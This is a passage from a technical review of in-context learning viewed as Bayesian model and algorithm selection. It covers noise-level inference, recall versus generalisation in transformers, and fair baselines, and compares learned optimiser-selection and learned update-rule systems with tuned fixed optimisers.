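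Any other predictor $f$ has a higher average squared error, and the excess is exactly the average of $(f - \hat y)^2$ over the mixture. Training therefore corrects errors most strongly on common prompts. If a family makes up 1% of the mixture and the network's predictions for it are off by 0.5, the loss rises by only 0.0025.

### How quickly the examples settle the choice

Take two equally common noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and suppose for now that the true weights $w$ are known. Each example then reveals its noise, $r = y - w \cdot x$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of $r$ is

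$$\log 5 - 48\,r^2 ,$$

measured in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Positive values favour the lower noise level. If the noise is 0.1, $r^2$ averages 0.01 and each example adds 1.13 nats of evidence for the correct level. If the noise is 0.5, $r^2$ averages 0.25 and each example adds 10.4 nats.

The rates differ because a small residual is plausible at both noise levels, but a large one is almost impossible at the lower level. No single example can favour the lower level by more than $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats. Residuals of 0.05, −0.12 and 0.08 give odds of 41 to 1 for the lower level. A fourth residual of 0.6 changes the odds to about 156,000 to 1 for the higher level.

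The evidence adds up across examples, so the choice becomes more certain as the prompt grows. If the noise level is 0.1 and each example provides the average amount of evidence, the correct level has a probability of 76% after one example, 91% after two and 99% after four. Individual prompts can differ from this average. When the noise level is 0.5, about 29% of examples have a residual below 0.18, which is evidence for the wrong level.

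If the weights were known, the prediction would be $w \cdot x$ at either noise level. The noise level matters only when the model has to estimate the weights, and then evidence about the noise level comes more slowly because a label far from its predicted value may reflect noise or a wrong estimate. Bai and colleagues use 20 inputs and random weights with variance 1/20, so the first label has a variance of about 1.01 at the lower noise level and 1.25 at the higher one. These distributions are so similar that the first example supplies only about 0.01 nats of evidence.

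Later examples provide more evidence as the estimate of the weights improves. A least-squares fit of $d$ weights to $n$ examples leaves $n - d$ independent residuals, each providing as much evidence as an example with known weights. With 40 examples and 20 weights, the 20 residuals provide about 23 nats if the noise is 0.1, which is more than enough to settle the choice.

### What pretraining has to supply

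The formula for the Bayes predictor requires the families, their shares and the distribution of tasks within each family. A transformer isn't given these directly, so it has to learn them from its training prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested how well this works for coin tosses. One transformer was trained on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability between 0 and 1. Both were then tested on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayes predictors for the two training distributions differ in loss by 2.290 bits, so the narrower training helped almost exactly as much as theory predicts.

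Knowledge of a family of functions can replace many examples in the prompt. Shi, Lai and colleagues used quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients, in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026). They trained one transformer on all such functions and another on a hidden two-dimensional subset, then tested both on new functions from the subset.

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer trained on the subset | Transformer trained on all quadratics | Ridge regression with 21 coefficients |
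|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

The numbers are mean squared errors. Among the tested lengths, ridge regression needed 20 examples to match the specialised transformer's error with four. The third column also shows that pretraining can fall short, because with 20 examples the general transformer's error was seven times ridge regression's.

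Shi and colleagues also prove an error bound with separate terms for the number of training prompts and the length of each prompt. With enough training prompts, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the prompt length, whatever the dimension of the task family. But the number of training prompts needed depends strongly on dimension. The term for training prompts shrinks as their number to the power $-2/(q+2)$, where $q$ grows with the dimensions of the task family and of the inputs. Halving this term takes 64 times as many prompts if $q = 10$ and 2,048 times as many if $q = 20$.

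For regression with mixed noise levels, the number of training prompts in Bai and colleagues' bound depends on the number of inputs, the number of noise levels and the lowest noise level. Halving the lowest level, when it is below 1, multiplies the number of prompts by 16. The error due to limited pretraining falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many. More pretraining does not reduce the error caused by the limited length of each prompt.

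These bounds give a sufficient number of prompts, provided training finds the weights with the lowest loss. They can be very pessimistic. For logistic regression with 20 inputs and 40 examples, the corresponding bound gives no useful guarantee below about 128 million prompts, mainly because it relies on a construction with an enormous number of attention heads.

### Recalling training tasks or solving new ones

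If pretraining uses a finite set of tasks, the Bayes predictor for those tasks treats each one as its own family and averages their weight vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. It does poorly on a new task because it can only combine the weight vectors of the training tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers behave this way.

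They drew $M$ random weight vectors for linear functions of eight inputs and trained an eight-layer transformer on prompts of up to 16 examples from these $M$ tasks. The noise variance was 0.25. They compared its predictions with two Bayes predictors. The first recalls the training tasks and gives task $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

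where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt. The second is ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor for the Gaussian distribution from which the training tasks came.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recalling predictor and failed on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much faster than the recalling predictor did. To find where the behaviour changes, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of prompts while keeping the tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought the transformer closer to recall. Above the threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, although recall would have given a lower training loss. At the standard training length, the transformer was trained on about 3,900 prompts for each of 32,768 tasks, so its move away from recall was not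 simply due to having too few prompts per task.

A limited ability to tell stored tasks apart does not seem to explain the result either. Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task into a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than the resulting predictor. The threshold rose only moderately with dimension, to roughly 32,768 tasks for 16 inputs and 65,536 for 32 inputs. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold. Adding layers or width to a small four-layer model raised it.

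Pretraining selects the network's strategy, which is either to recall tasks or to solve new ones. In-context selection happens only within that strategy, when the prompt determines the answer.

### Retrieving a task group and learning a task

A single Bayes predictor can also move from recall to learning as the prompt grows. Lin and Lee show this with a pretraining distribution in which linear tasks form several groups. The weights of each group cluster around a centre, and each group has its own typical inputs. Examples in the prompt change the probabilities the Bayes predictor assigns to the groups, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval, and move its estimated weights away from the group's centre, which they call task learning.

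Retrieval is usually faster, and it can temporarily make predictions worse. In a simplified version with one-dimensional inputs and two groups, group A has weights near 1 and inputs around 1, and group B has weights near −1 and inputs around −1. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.2 for the weights, 2 for the inputs and 1 for the label noise. The prompt comes from a new task with weight 0. All the prompt's inputs, including the query, equal 1, and its labels average 0. The correct prediction is 0, and the labels favour neither group, but each input adds 0.5 nats of evidence for group A.

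| Examples | Probability of group A | Estimated weight within group A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The first few examples make the predictor confident in the wrong group, so its error rises, and it takes many more examples to correct the weight. Lin and Lee call this rise "early ascent". Their model also explains why examples with wrong labels can help at first. Such examples may still identify the right group, but as the prompt grows, the predictor begins to fit the wrong labels. The analysis assumes a network that has reached the Bayes predictor, so it describes ideal behaviour, which training may not produce.

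### Strategies that compete during training

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) followed the choice between recall and learning during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. The sets contained between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten possible states.

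Four strategies accounted for the trained models' predictions. A model could retrieve the training chains that best fit the sequence, or it could infer the next state from the sequence alone. Either approach could use how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another. To tell these strategies apart, Park and colleagues shuffled the sequence, which destroys information about which state follows which but keeps the frequencies of single states. They also checked whether the predictions for an unfamiliar chain were closer to the training chains than to a new random set.

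With more than about 64 training chains and enough training, the models predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones, but this ability could fade. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 training steps but later rose again, while performance on the training chains did not get worse. Inference from pairs appeared first, but retrieval from pairs, which predicts the training chains better, gradually replaced it.

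The change was gradual, and the models blended strategies along the way. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four strategies to a model's predictions on training chains, then used the same weights to predict how the model's error on new chains would change.

The number of chains needed before inference from pairs appeared depended on model size and task complexity. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, probably because it could memorise more. With only two states per chain, even 2,048 chains were not enough. A two-state chain has two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so it is much easier to memorise.

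Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this competition into a formula. They studied linear regression, classification and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. In each case they compared a memorising predictor $M$, which recalls the training tasks, with a generalising predictor $G$, which is the Bayes predictor for the distribution that produced those tasks. They treat training as if it were collecting evidence about the two, with log odds

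$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The first term measures fit, where $N$ is the number of training steps, and $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks. The second term measures complexity, where $K$ is the size of a predictor's code and data after compression. The memorising predictor $M$ stores every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The simpler predictor $G$ dominates early in training, and $M$ takes over once its better fit outweighs its greater complexity.

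The model's prediction is then a blend, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the outputs of 11 training runs, without using the networks' weights. Across 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions. It matched 92% of the classification models' answers and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn models' predictions.

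The formula also predicts that memorising takes over when $\eta = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the switch to memorising take four times as long. The time before the switch should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the experiments.

This conflicts with part of the account by Raventós and colleagues, in which more training above the threshold only brings the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, though they observed it for urns and not for regression. Their formula is consistent with both results, because when $L_G$ and $L_M$ are almost equal, memorising can take over too late for any practical training run to reach that point.

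The blending weight depends on the length of training and the number of tasks but is the same for every prompt. The formula therefore predicts which strategy a network acquires. In-context selection happens inside $M$ and $G$, which each weigh tasks by the evidence in the prompt. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task on which strategies cooperate as well as compete, because the one that eventually wins first helps its rival to emerge. The winning strategy combines stored knowledge with information from the prompt.

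### State-space models and expert gates

Like transformers, selective state-space models such as Mamba can approach the Bayes predictor. They read the prompt in order and keep a fixed-size hidden state, which they update by a rule that depends on the input. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) compares this update with the Kalman filter, the exact Bayesian method for tracking a hidden quantity that changes by linear rules with Gaussian noise. The paper proves that a simplified state-space model approaches the Bayes predictor for such data as the prompt grows, if the network is expressive enough and training reaches a global optimum. After training on 100,000 synthetic tasks, a one-layer version came very close to the Bayes predictor, while a one-layer linear-attention transformer levelled off at a higher error.

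Zhang and Xing conclude that state-space models have an advantage over transformers on data of this kind, but their theoretical baseline is weak. It treats the transformer as a method that ignores the order of the observations $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and its formula reduces to

$$\frac{1}{k+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i ,$$

a slightly shrunken average of everything seen so far. A transformer with several layers and position information can do much better. On several kinds of Markov sequences, where order is essential, Feder and Urbanke's largest transformers came within 0.01 bits per token of the Bayes predictor. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) gives a more balanced comparison. Mamba did best at tracking hidden states, but it struggled on tasks that require looking up an arbitrary earlier item, which attention does easily.

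Other work builds the posterior weights into the design of the network. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (Li and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies experiments that assign people to one of two treatments and adjust the assignment as results arrive. Good assignment requires estimating how outcomes depend on a person's characteristics, and the right estimator depends on how smooth that relationship is. The paper's theoretical network has several experts, each a form of ridge regression suited to one level of smoothness. A gate scores each expert by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and turns the scores into weights. These weights approximate the posterior probabilities of the smoothness levels, as in the formula at the start of this section.

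The transformer they trained had no such gate. It learned from the answers of a Bayesian teacher that averages over smoothness levels, and it never received the level. As the amount of data grew, its error still fell faster on smoother functions. On a log-log scale, the slope ranged from −0.45 for the roughest of seven levels to −0.95 for the smoothest, compared with theoretical values for squared error of −0.50 and −0.86. The experiment is therefore evidence that the transformer learned to adapt to smoothness, but it does not show that a gate produces this adaptation.

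### Testing the Bayesian account

The claim that a network behaves like a Bayes predictor is informative only if the assumed task distribution is fixed before the test. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks did not behave like the Bayes predictor for those tasks, but they closely matched the one for a Gaussian distribution. If researchers could choose the distribution after seeing the results, they could describe almost any sensible behaviour as Bayesian.

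Feder and Urbanke meet this requirement by calculating the Bayes predictor from the training distribution alone. To test the choice among families, they trained transformers on an equal mixture of three kinds of Markov sequence with 64 symbols and compared them with the exact Bayes predictor, which weights the three families by their posterior probabilities. After four symbols, the loss of two-layer transformers was about 0.02 bits higher than the Bayes predictor's. In two runs with four-layer transformers, it was 0.005 and 0.003 bits higher.

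The Bayes predictor also accounted for the transformer's errors. In one test, the symbols were pairs whose two parts evolve independently, and Feder and Urbanke applied a hidden relabelling that broke this structure. In the harder version, the predicted remaining excess loss was 2.237 bits per symbol, and the transformer's was 2.309. This match is stronger evidence that the transformer behaves like the Bayes predictor than high accuracy would be, because many good methods are accurate on familiar data but few would fail by the same amount.

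The account fails when the shared structure is hard to find. In another experiment, each sequence used a different, hidden assignment of pairs to symbols. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits relative to a predictor that knows the true source. The excess loss was 0.038 bits for the full Bayes predictor and 0.124 for a Bayes predictor that ignores the pair structure. The small transformers had learned roughly the right method for a simpler family. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, so the gap came from limited capacity and training, not a basic inability to use such structure.

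Even a perfect match would not show how the network makes its predictions. A network that validates candidates can come close to the same predictions without computing a posterior probability. In an example from Li and Simchi-Levi, a second transformer learned to assign treatments like a Bayesian teacher, which first estimates the mean and variability of the outcomes under each treatment. When they artificially increased the variability under one treatment, the transformer assigned that treatment more often in 95.6% of cases, as it should. But linear probes of its layers found only the final assignment probability, not the teacher's estimates. The estimates might be present in a form that linear probes miss, or the network might reach the same decision without them.

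Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from a network's MLP layers when its behaviour suggested retrieval, but not when it suggested inference from pairs. This is some evidence that the two strategies differ internally as well as in their predictions, but it does not show that the network weights the stored chains by their posterior probabilities.

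## Learned selection compared with fixed algorithms and optimisers

If a model selects algorithms well, its average error over several task families should be lower than that of any fixed algorithm. How much lower depends on how much the families differ and which methods researchers compare it with. Researchers have made similar comparisons for systems that choose between optimisers (solvers for general minimisation problems) during a real optimisation run and output their choices directly.

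### What a fair comparison needs

Consider prompts with 20 inputs and 20 examples, half with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and half with 0.5. If the true weights have variance 1/20, the best ridge penalties are 0.01 and 0.25. For large problems with as many examples as inputs, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ has an expected squared error of about

$$\frac{1}{q}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2(q-1)^2}{4}\right), \qquad q=\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{\lambda}},$$

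not counting the noise in the query's own label. The first term in the brackets is the error from shrinking the true weights, and the second is the error from fitting the noise. The table applies this approximation to several reference methods.

| Reference method | Error at noise 0.1 | Error at noise 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, penalty for low noise (0.01) | 0.095 | 1.180 | 0.637 |
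| Ridge, penalty for high noise (0.25) | 0.248 | 0.390 | 0.319 |
| Best fixed blend of these two | 0.203 | 0.411 | 0.307 |
| Best single penalty (0.13) | 0.187 | 0.416 | 0.301 |
| Oracle | 0.095 | 0.390 | 0.243 |

A selecting model must at least beat the best single fixed algorithm, which here is ridge regression with a compromise penalty. Comparing it only with ridge regression using the two specialised penalties would make selection look better than it is. The low-noise penalty is a very weak baseline because it does badly on half of the prompts.

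A fixed blend always combines the two ridge predictions in the same proportions. On this mixture it can't beat the best single penalty, whose average error of 0.301 is the lowest of all rules that are linear in the labels. A model whose average error is clearly below 0.301 must therefore adjust its method to the labels in the prompt.

The oracle is given the noise level and applies the best penalty for that family. The Bayes predictor for the mixture has to infer the level from the examples, so its error lies between 0.243 and 0.301. A trained model that falls short of the oracle may therefore be as good as possible. Where researchers can compute the Bayes predictor, they can use it to separate this unavoidable error from error caused by imperfect training. A conventional selector, such as ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty, is also a useful baseline because it adapts to the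 prompt without pretraining.

All the methods should receive the same examples, and the fixed ones should have their settings tuned on the pretraining data, since the trained model has learned from it too. The comparison should also include compute. Pretraining happens once, and its compute breaks even after a number of uses equal to the pretraining compute divided by the compute saved per use. A ridge fit with 20 inputs takes almost no computation, so on problems of this size only better predictions can justify pretraining a transformer.

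### One transformer on two task families

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on prompts with 20 inputs, using the ReLU attention from their proofs. They first trained a separate model for each of five task families. On four families, the model came close to the best standard method. On the fifth, sparse regression with three non-zero weights and 10 examples, the model beat least squares but matched Lasso only for some of the penalties tested. It therefore exploited sparsity less fully than a well-tuned Lasso.

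They then trained one model on a mixture of noiseless linear regression and classification, and another on a mixture of four noise levels from 0.1 to 1. Each model came close to the best baseline on both of the tasks they tested it on. Neither mixture included sparse regression, so these experiments don't test the choice between Lasso and ridge regression. Evidence on that choice comes from the mixture of dense and sparse functions in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*.

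Bai and colleagues repeated the experiments with a GPT-2 model, which makes a prediction after every example. At noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, it nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty for each level, at every prompt length up to 40 examples. With 20 examples, as in the table above, it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty for both levels. Ridge regression with the right penalty for each level is in effect an oracle. The Bayes predictor can't beat this oracle on average, so a model this close to the oracle is also close to the Bayes predictor.

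Models trained on only one of the noise levels did well at that level and worse at the other, so not every transformer trained on noisy regression suits both. The comparison is also demanding for the mixed model, which sees only half as many prompts at each level as the model trained on that level alone, if all the models train for equally long.

The mixture of regression and classification gave the same pattern. One model matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification, while models trained on only one task did worse on the other. This mixture is an easier test than mixed noise levels, because a single label is enough to tell classification from regression.

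Comparisons with fixed baselines in these experiments show that the model adapts, but not that it adapts better than a conventional selector would. Vladymyrov and colleagues compared their networks with a tuned selector on mixed noise levels, and the networks did better in most settings.

### A separate model for each setting

The earlier experiments in *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) are not evidence of selection from the prompt, though they are easy to mistake for it. Li, Ildiz and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 12 layers and 8 heads on three kinds of data. On regression with a noise level of 1, the model matched ridge regression with the best of five penalties. On partially observed linear dynamical systems, it beat least-squares predictors that use a fixed number of past observations.

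The remaining setting had no noise, but the weights differed in typical size. The first had a variance of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on, down to 1/400 for the twentieth. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of these variances, the Bayes predictor is a weighted form of ridge regression:

$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The predictor shrinks the weights that are usually small more strongly than the others. As the noise approaches zero, it still selects the most plausible of all the weight vectors that fit the examples. The transformer matched this predictor. The predictor has an advantage over ordinary least squares only for prompts with fewer than 20 examples, because 20 noiseless examples determine all 20 weights.

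Li and colleagues trained a new model for each setting. Pretraining therefore fixed the noise level and the matrix $\Sigma$, and no single model had to choose between them. Their paper does interpret in-context learning as model selection, but it presents this as a hypothesis. It assumes that a transformer can do about as well as the best fit from each of $H$ classes of functions, with an extra error $\varepsilon$ that may vary. The lowest average error over prompts of increasing length is then at most

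$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\min_{h}\big(\mathrm{risk}(h,m)+\varepsilon_{h,m}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{risk}(h,m)$ is the expected error of the best fit from class $h$ to $m$ examples. The minimum is inside the sum, so the best class can change as the prompt grows. Suppose that a simple class always has an error of 0.4, and a richer one has an error of $2/m$, but never more than 1. Over prompt lengths from 0 to 9, the simple class averages 0.40 and the richer one 0.57, while choosing the better class at each length gives 0.35.

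A statistician who already knew that the tasks were linear could estimate $\Sigma$ from the weight vectors of the training tasks, using a number of tasks proportional to the number of inputs, $d$. In Li and colleagues' experiments with 5, 10 and 20 inputs, the transformer's error on new tasks depended on the number of training tasks divided by $d^2$, so the number needed to reach a given error grew in proportion to $d^2$. They conclude that the transformer may use its training tasks less efficiently than the best possible method. Models with up to 64 times as many parameters needed about the same number of tasks.

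### Comparison with standard meta-learners

Ridge regression and Lasso don't learn from earlier tasks, so they give a pretrained transformer an easy advantage. In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2025), Wu, Wang and Yao used opponents that also learn from them. Each one has a fixed method for using the examples and learns the details from the training tasks:

- MatchNet compares the query with every example and combines the examples' labels according to how similar they are.
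- ProtoNet averages the examples of each class into a prototype and compares the query with the prototypes.
- A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses all the examples into one vector and passes it to a prediction network together with the query.

Wu and colleagues generated three types of classification task, each best learned by one of the three meta-learners. A transformer trained on a single type performed about as well as the best meta-learner for that type and drew the same boundaries between the classes. When all four learners were trained on a mixture of the three types, only the transformer came close to the specialists trained on each type alone. All four had the same training tasks, so better data cannot explain the transformer's advantage.

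Wu and colleagues argue that this is not algorithm selection, although it resembles it. They define a selector strictly, as a system that tests MatchNet, ProtoNet and the CNP on held-out examples from the prompt and applies the best one. Such a system would fail on a task that none of the three can learn. They tested the transformer on one such task, in which the label depends only on whether a point lies within a certain distance of the origin. The transformer's accuracy rose as the prompt grew, although it remained below the optimum. It had therefore learned more than how to choose among those three methods.

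They also argue that a true selector would apply methods that work for any input distribution, but accuracy fell when the distribution changed, even on familiar types of task. This argument is less convincing because a network can select the right method and still carry it out only approximately, with errors that grow on unusual inputs.

Both arguments concern a fixed list of three named algorithms. They don't contradict in-context algorithm selection in the broader sense, in which one model behaves like different algorithms on different prompts. But they show that comparing a model with the best method for each family cannot reveal the full range of what it has learned. Revealing that range requires tasks from outside the training mixture.

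### Choosing an optimiser during a run

A controller outside the optimiser can make the choice explicit. In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (2026), van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa present such a system, called RL2CO. Its policy, a small recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), repeatedly picks an optimiser and the number of iterations for which it should run. There are four optimisers:

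| Optimiser | How it works | Uses curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Estimates curvature from recent steps and changes in the gradient | Yes, approximately |
| Rprop | Uses only the signs of the gradient and adapts a step size for each variable | No |
| CR-FM-NES | Samples candidate solutions around a moving average | No gradients |
| MR15-GA | Mutates the best candidates and adapts the mutation rate | No gradients |

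The available solvers include L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that uses approximate second-order information, but not exact Newton steps or plain gradient descent. The system therefore tests whether a learned policy can switch solvers, but not whether it can choose between gradient descent and Newton's method.

At each decision, the policy receives the recent average loss, the best loss so far, the optimiser in use, the best loss each optimiser has reached and the share of the budget spent. It also receives three descriptors of the problem, such as its dimension or noise level. The loss values are scaled using the problem's lowest possible loss, which a user would rarely know in advance. The policy therefore has more information than a transformer that must infer the task family from an unlabelled prompt.

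The policy can run an optimiser for 10, 100 or 1,000 iterations, then continue with it or switch to another. When it switches, it gives the new optimiser the best solution found so far and a typical step size. Without the step size, the new optimiser would search on a large scale again and lose much of the progress. L-BFGS still starts with an empty memory each time, because its stored curvature may not apply at the new position.

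Van der Schelling and colleagues ran 52 optimisers and random search 25 times each on 3,024 benchmark problems, for a total of about 4 million runs. The benchmarks included noisy functions and functions of up to 1,024 variables. From the results, they selected 100 training problems and four optimisers so that choosing well would matter as much as possible and no single optimiser would dominate. They chose 100 test problems from the remaining functions by the same procedure, so the design of the main test favours selection.

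Performance is the share of target values that a method reaches within a given number of function evaluations. The 51 targets for each problem range from values that random search often reaches to within $10^{-8}$ of the minimum. There are three main references:

- The single best solver is the one optimiser that does best overall.
- The virtual best solver uses the best optimiser for each individual run, chosen with hindsight.
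- The random schedule switches among the same four optimisers at random.

On the test problems, the learned policy reached more targets than any single optimiser, except at budgets below about one evaluation per variable, where L-BFGS led. The policy also beat the random schedule. Only its lead over the random schedule is evidence of informed choice, because switching optimisers helps even when the choice is random. On the training problems, two of the three random schedules ended ahead of the best single optimiser.

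The virtual best solver keeps one optimiser for the whole run, so the policy can outperform it by switching optimisers partway through. On a function with a broad basin and many small local minima, the policy started with CR-FM-NES to find the right region, then switched to L-BFGS to reach the bottom. It reached the targets sooner than the virtual best solver.

Tests on other collections, which nobody had selected to favour switching, gave mixed results:

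| Test problems | Value of a good choice | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CEC 2005 competition functions | Large | Ahead of all four optimisers, but clearly only late in the run |
| CEC 2017 competition functions | Small | Same as the random schedule, near the best single optimiser |
| CEC 2013 large-scale functions | Small | Same as the random schedule, near the best single optimiser |
| 90 random quadratic functions | One optimiser clearly best | Kept to L-BFGS |
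| Training small neural classifiers | Best optimiser changes with the budget | Poor start, then recovered |
| Tuning three settings of another optimiser | CR-FM-NES about ten times faster than gradient methods | Faster than any single optimiser |

The quadratic functions are noiseless least-squares problems with 10 to 50 unknowns, similar to those that transformers solve in context. Methods that use curvature suit such problems, and the policy correctly chose L-BFGS even though it had not been trained on this family. On the small classifiers, it started with the genetic algorithm MR15-GA, and its results improved after it switched to Rprop.

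The policy works only with the four optimisers it was trained on and must be retrained from scratch to add another. The length of each run with an optimiser is also measured in iterations, although one optimiser's iteration can require far more function evaluations than another's.

### Predicting the step size from the run so far

POP (short for prior-fitted optimizer policies) always takes gradient steps, but it decides how long they should be. Kobiolka, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, use a transformer with 166,000 parameters that reads the positions, function values and gradients from the run so far. It outputs a step size for each coordinate, and the update is

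$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta_t \odot \nabla f(x_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the list of step sizes and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Because the history of the run serves as the prompt, POP resembles in-context learning more closely than RL2CO does. The same weights produce different behaviour on different functions. On bowl-shaped functions, POP moves quickly to the minimum and stays there. On functions with several valleys, it takes larger steps out of one valley to explore others.

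This flexibility covers only the step size. In an ablation, Kobiolka and colleagues let the network predict the next point directly, which would allow any update rule. The average improvement was slightly smaller, at 0.199 compared with 0.213, where 0.2 means that the best value fell by a fifth of the range covered by the random starting points. For a network of this size, gradient descent with well-chosen steps was easier to learn than an unrestricted update rule.

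The training functions had two variables and mixed smooth random surfaces with quadratic bowls. On new functions of the same kind with 8 variables, POP's improvement was 0.243, compared with 0.183 for L-BFGS, the best of the four baselines. With 32 variables, POP's improvement was 0.251, compared with 0.181 for random search, the best baseline at that size. The learning rates of the gradient-based baselines were tuned on functions of two variables, so they may not have suited the larger problems.

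The main test used 47 standard functions with one to six variables, and all the baselines kept their default settings. POP had the best average rank, but TPE, which models the function to choose the next point, had a lower average distance from the optimum. This is possible because average rank depends on how often a method beats the others, not by how much, so a few large failures affect it little. POP's rank did not differ statistically significantly from that of L-BFGS, TPE or differential evolution.

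POP's training used 12.8 million runs, each with 10 starting points and 40 steps, for a total of 640 million function evaluations. If POP saved 50 evaluations on every later problem, it would have to solve 12.8 million problems to save as many as its training used. This comparison overstates the burden of training, because the training functions are quick to compute and the whole training took about 10 hours on one GPU. Training POP makes most sense when each later evaluation is a computationally demanding simulation. Kobiolka and colleagues have not yet applied POP to training machine-learning models.

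### Learned update rules and tuned Adam

Learned rules for training neural networks are usually compared with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent size. Adam's performance depends strongly on its learning rate, so outperforming an untuned Adam is weak evidence that a learned rule is better than a good fixed one.

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) compared a learned update rule with a tuned baseline. Their rule, also called Celo2, is a very small network that computes an update for each parameter from its gradient history. They trained it for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. They tested Celo2 and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at seven learning rates and kept the best result for each. Celo2 did better when training language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, a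 million times larger than its training tasks. On Atari games, it was about equal to AdamW.

Much of Celo2 is hand-designed. It passes the learned update through a Newton–Schulz iteration, which evens out the update's size across directions, and uses AdamW for some parameters. Muon, the best hand-designed optimiser in the comparison, applies the same iteration to an ordinary running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Muon ended with a loss of 3.3564. Celo2 ended at 3.3679 in its default form and at 3.3559 with a scaling factor taken from Muon. The learned part therefore lowered the loss by at most 0.0005 compared with a simple average.

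Comparing Celo2 with VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, shows why a stated compute budget matters. VeLO's training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly 2.9 million device-hours, and it still failed to generalise to the largest language models. However, VeLO sets its own step sizes and needs one run per task, whereas Celo2's result comes from the best of seven runs. Each Celo2 step can also take about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step, and at that rate Celo2 needs at least 23% fewer steps than Adam to finish sooner.

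*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) reports gains over Adam after even less training, 0.87 GPU-hours. The optimiser stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, which are short for recent gradients and longer for older ones. A network with about 37,000 parameters assigns a weight to each average, and the weighted sum gives the update. In this comparison, Adam kept its default learning rate for every task.

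| Language model | Which parameters the learned rule updates | Final loss, learned rule | Final loss, Adam alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | All | 3.889 | 3.815 |
| BERT-Tiny | All except embeddings and output layer | 3.463 | 3.810 |
| GPT-Tiny | All | 4.299 | 4.268 |
| GPT-Tiny | All except embeddings and output layer | 4.250 | 4.268 |

When the learned rule updated every parameter, it performed worse than Adam on both models. It did better than Adam alone when Adam handled the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and the output layer, so the best results came from a combination that the researchers specified by hand. On GPT-Tiny, this combination improved on Adam by 0.4%, while a step that used the learned rule for every parameter took 2.3 times as long as an Adam step. The learned optimiser also needed more than eight times as much memory as Adam on both models.

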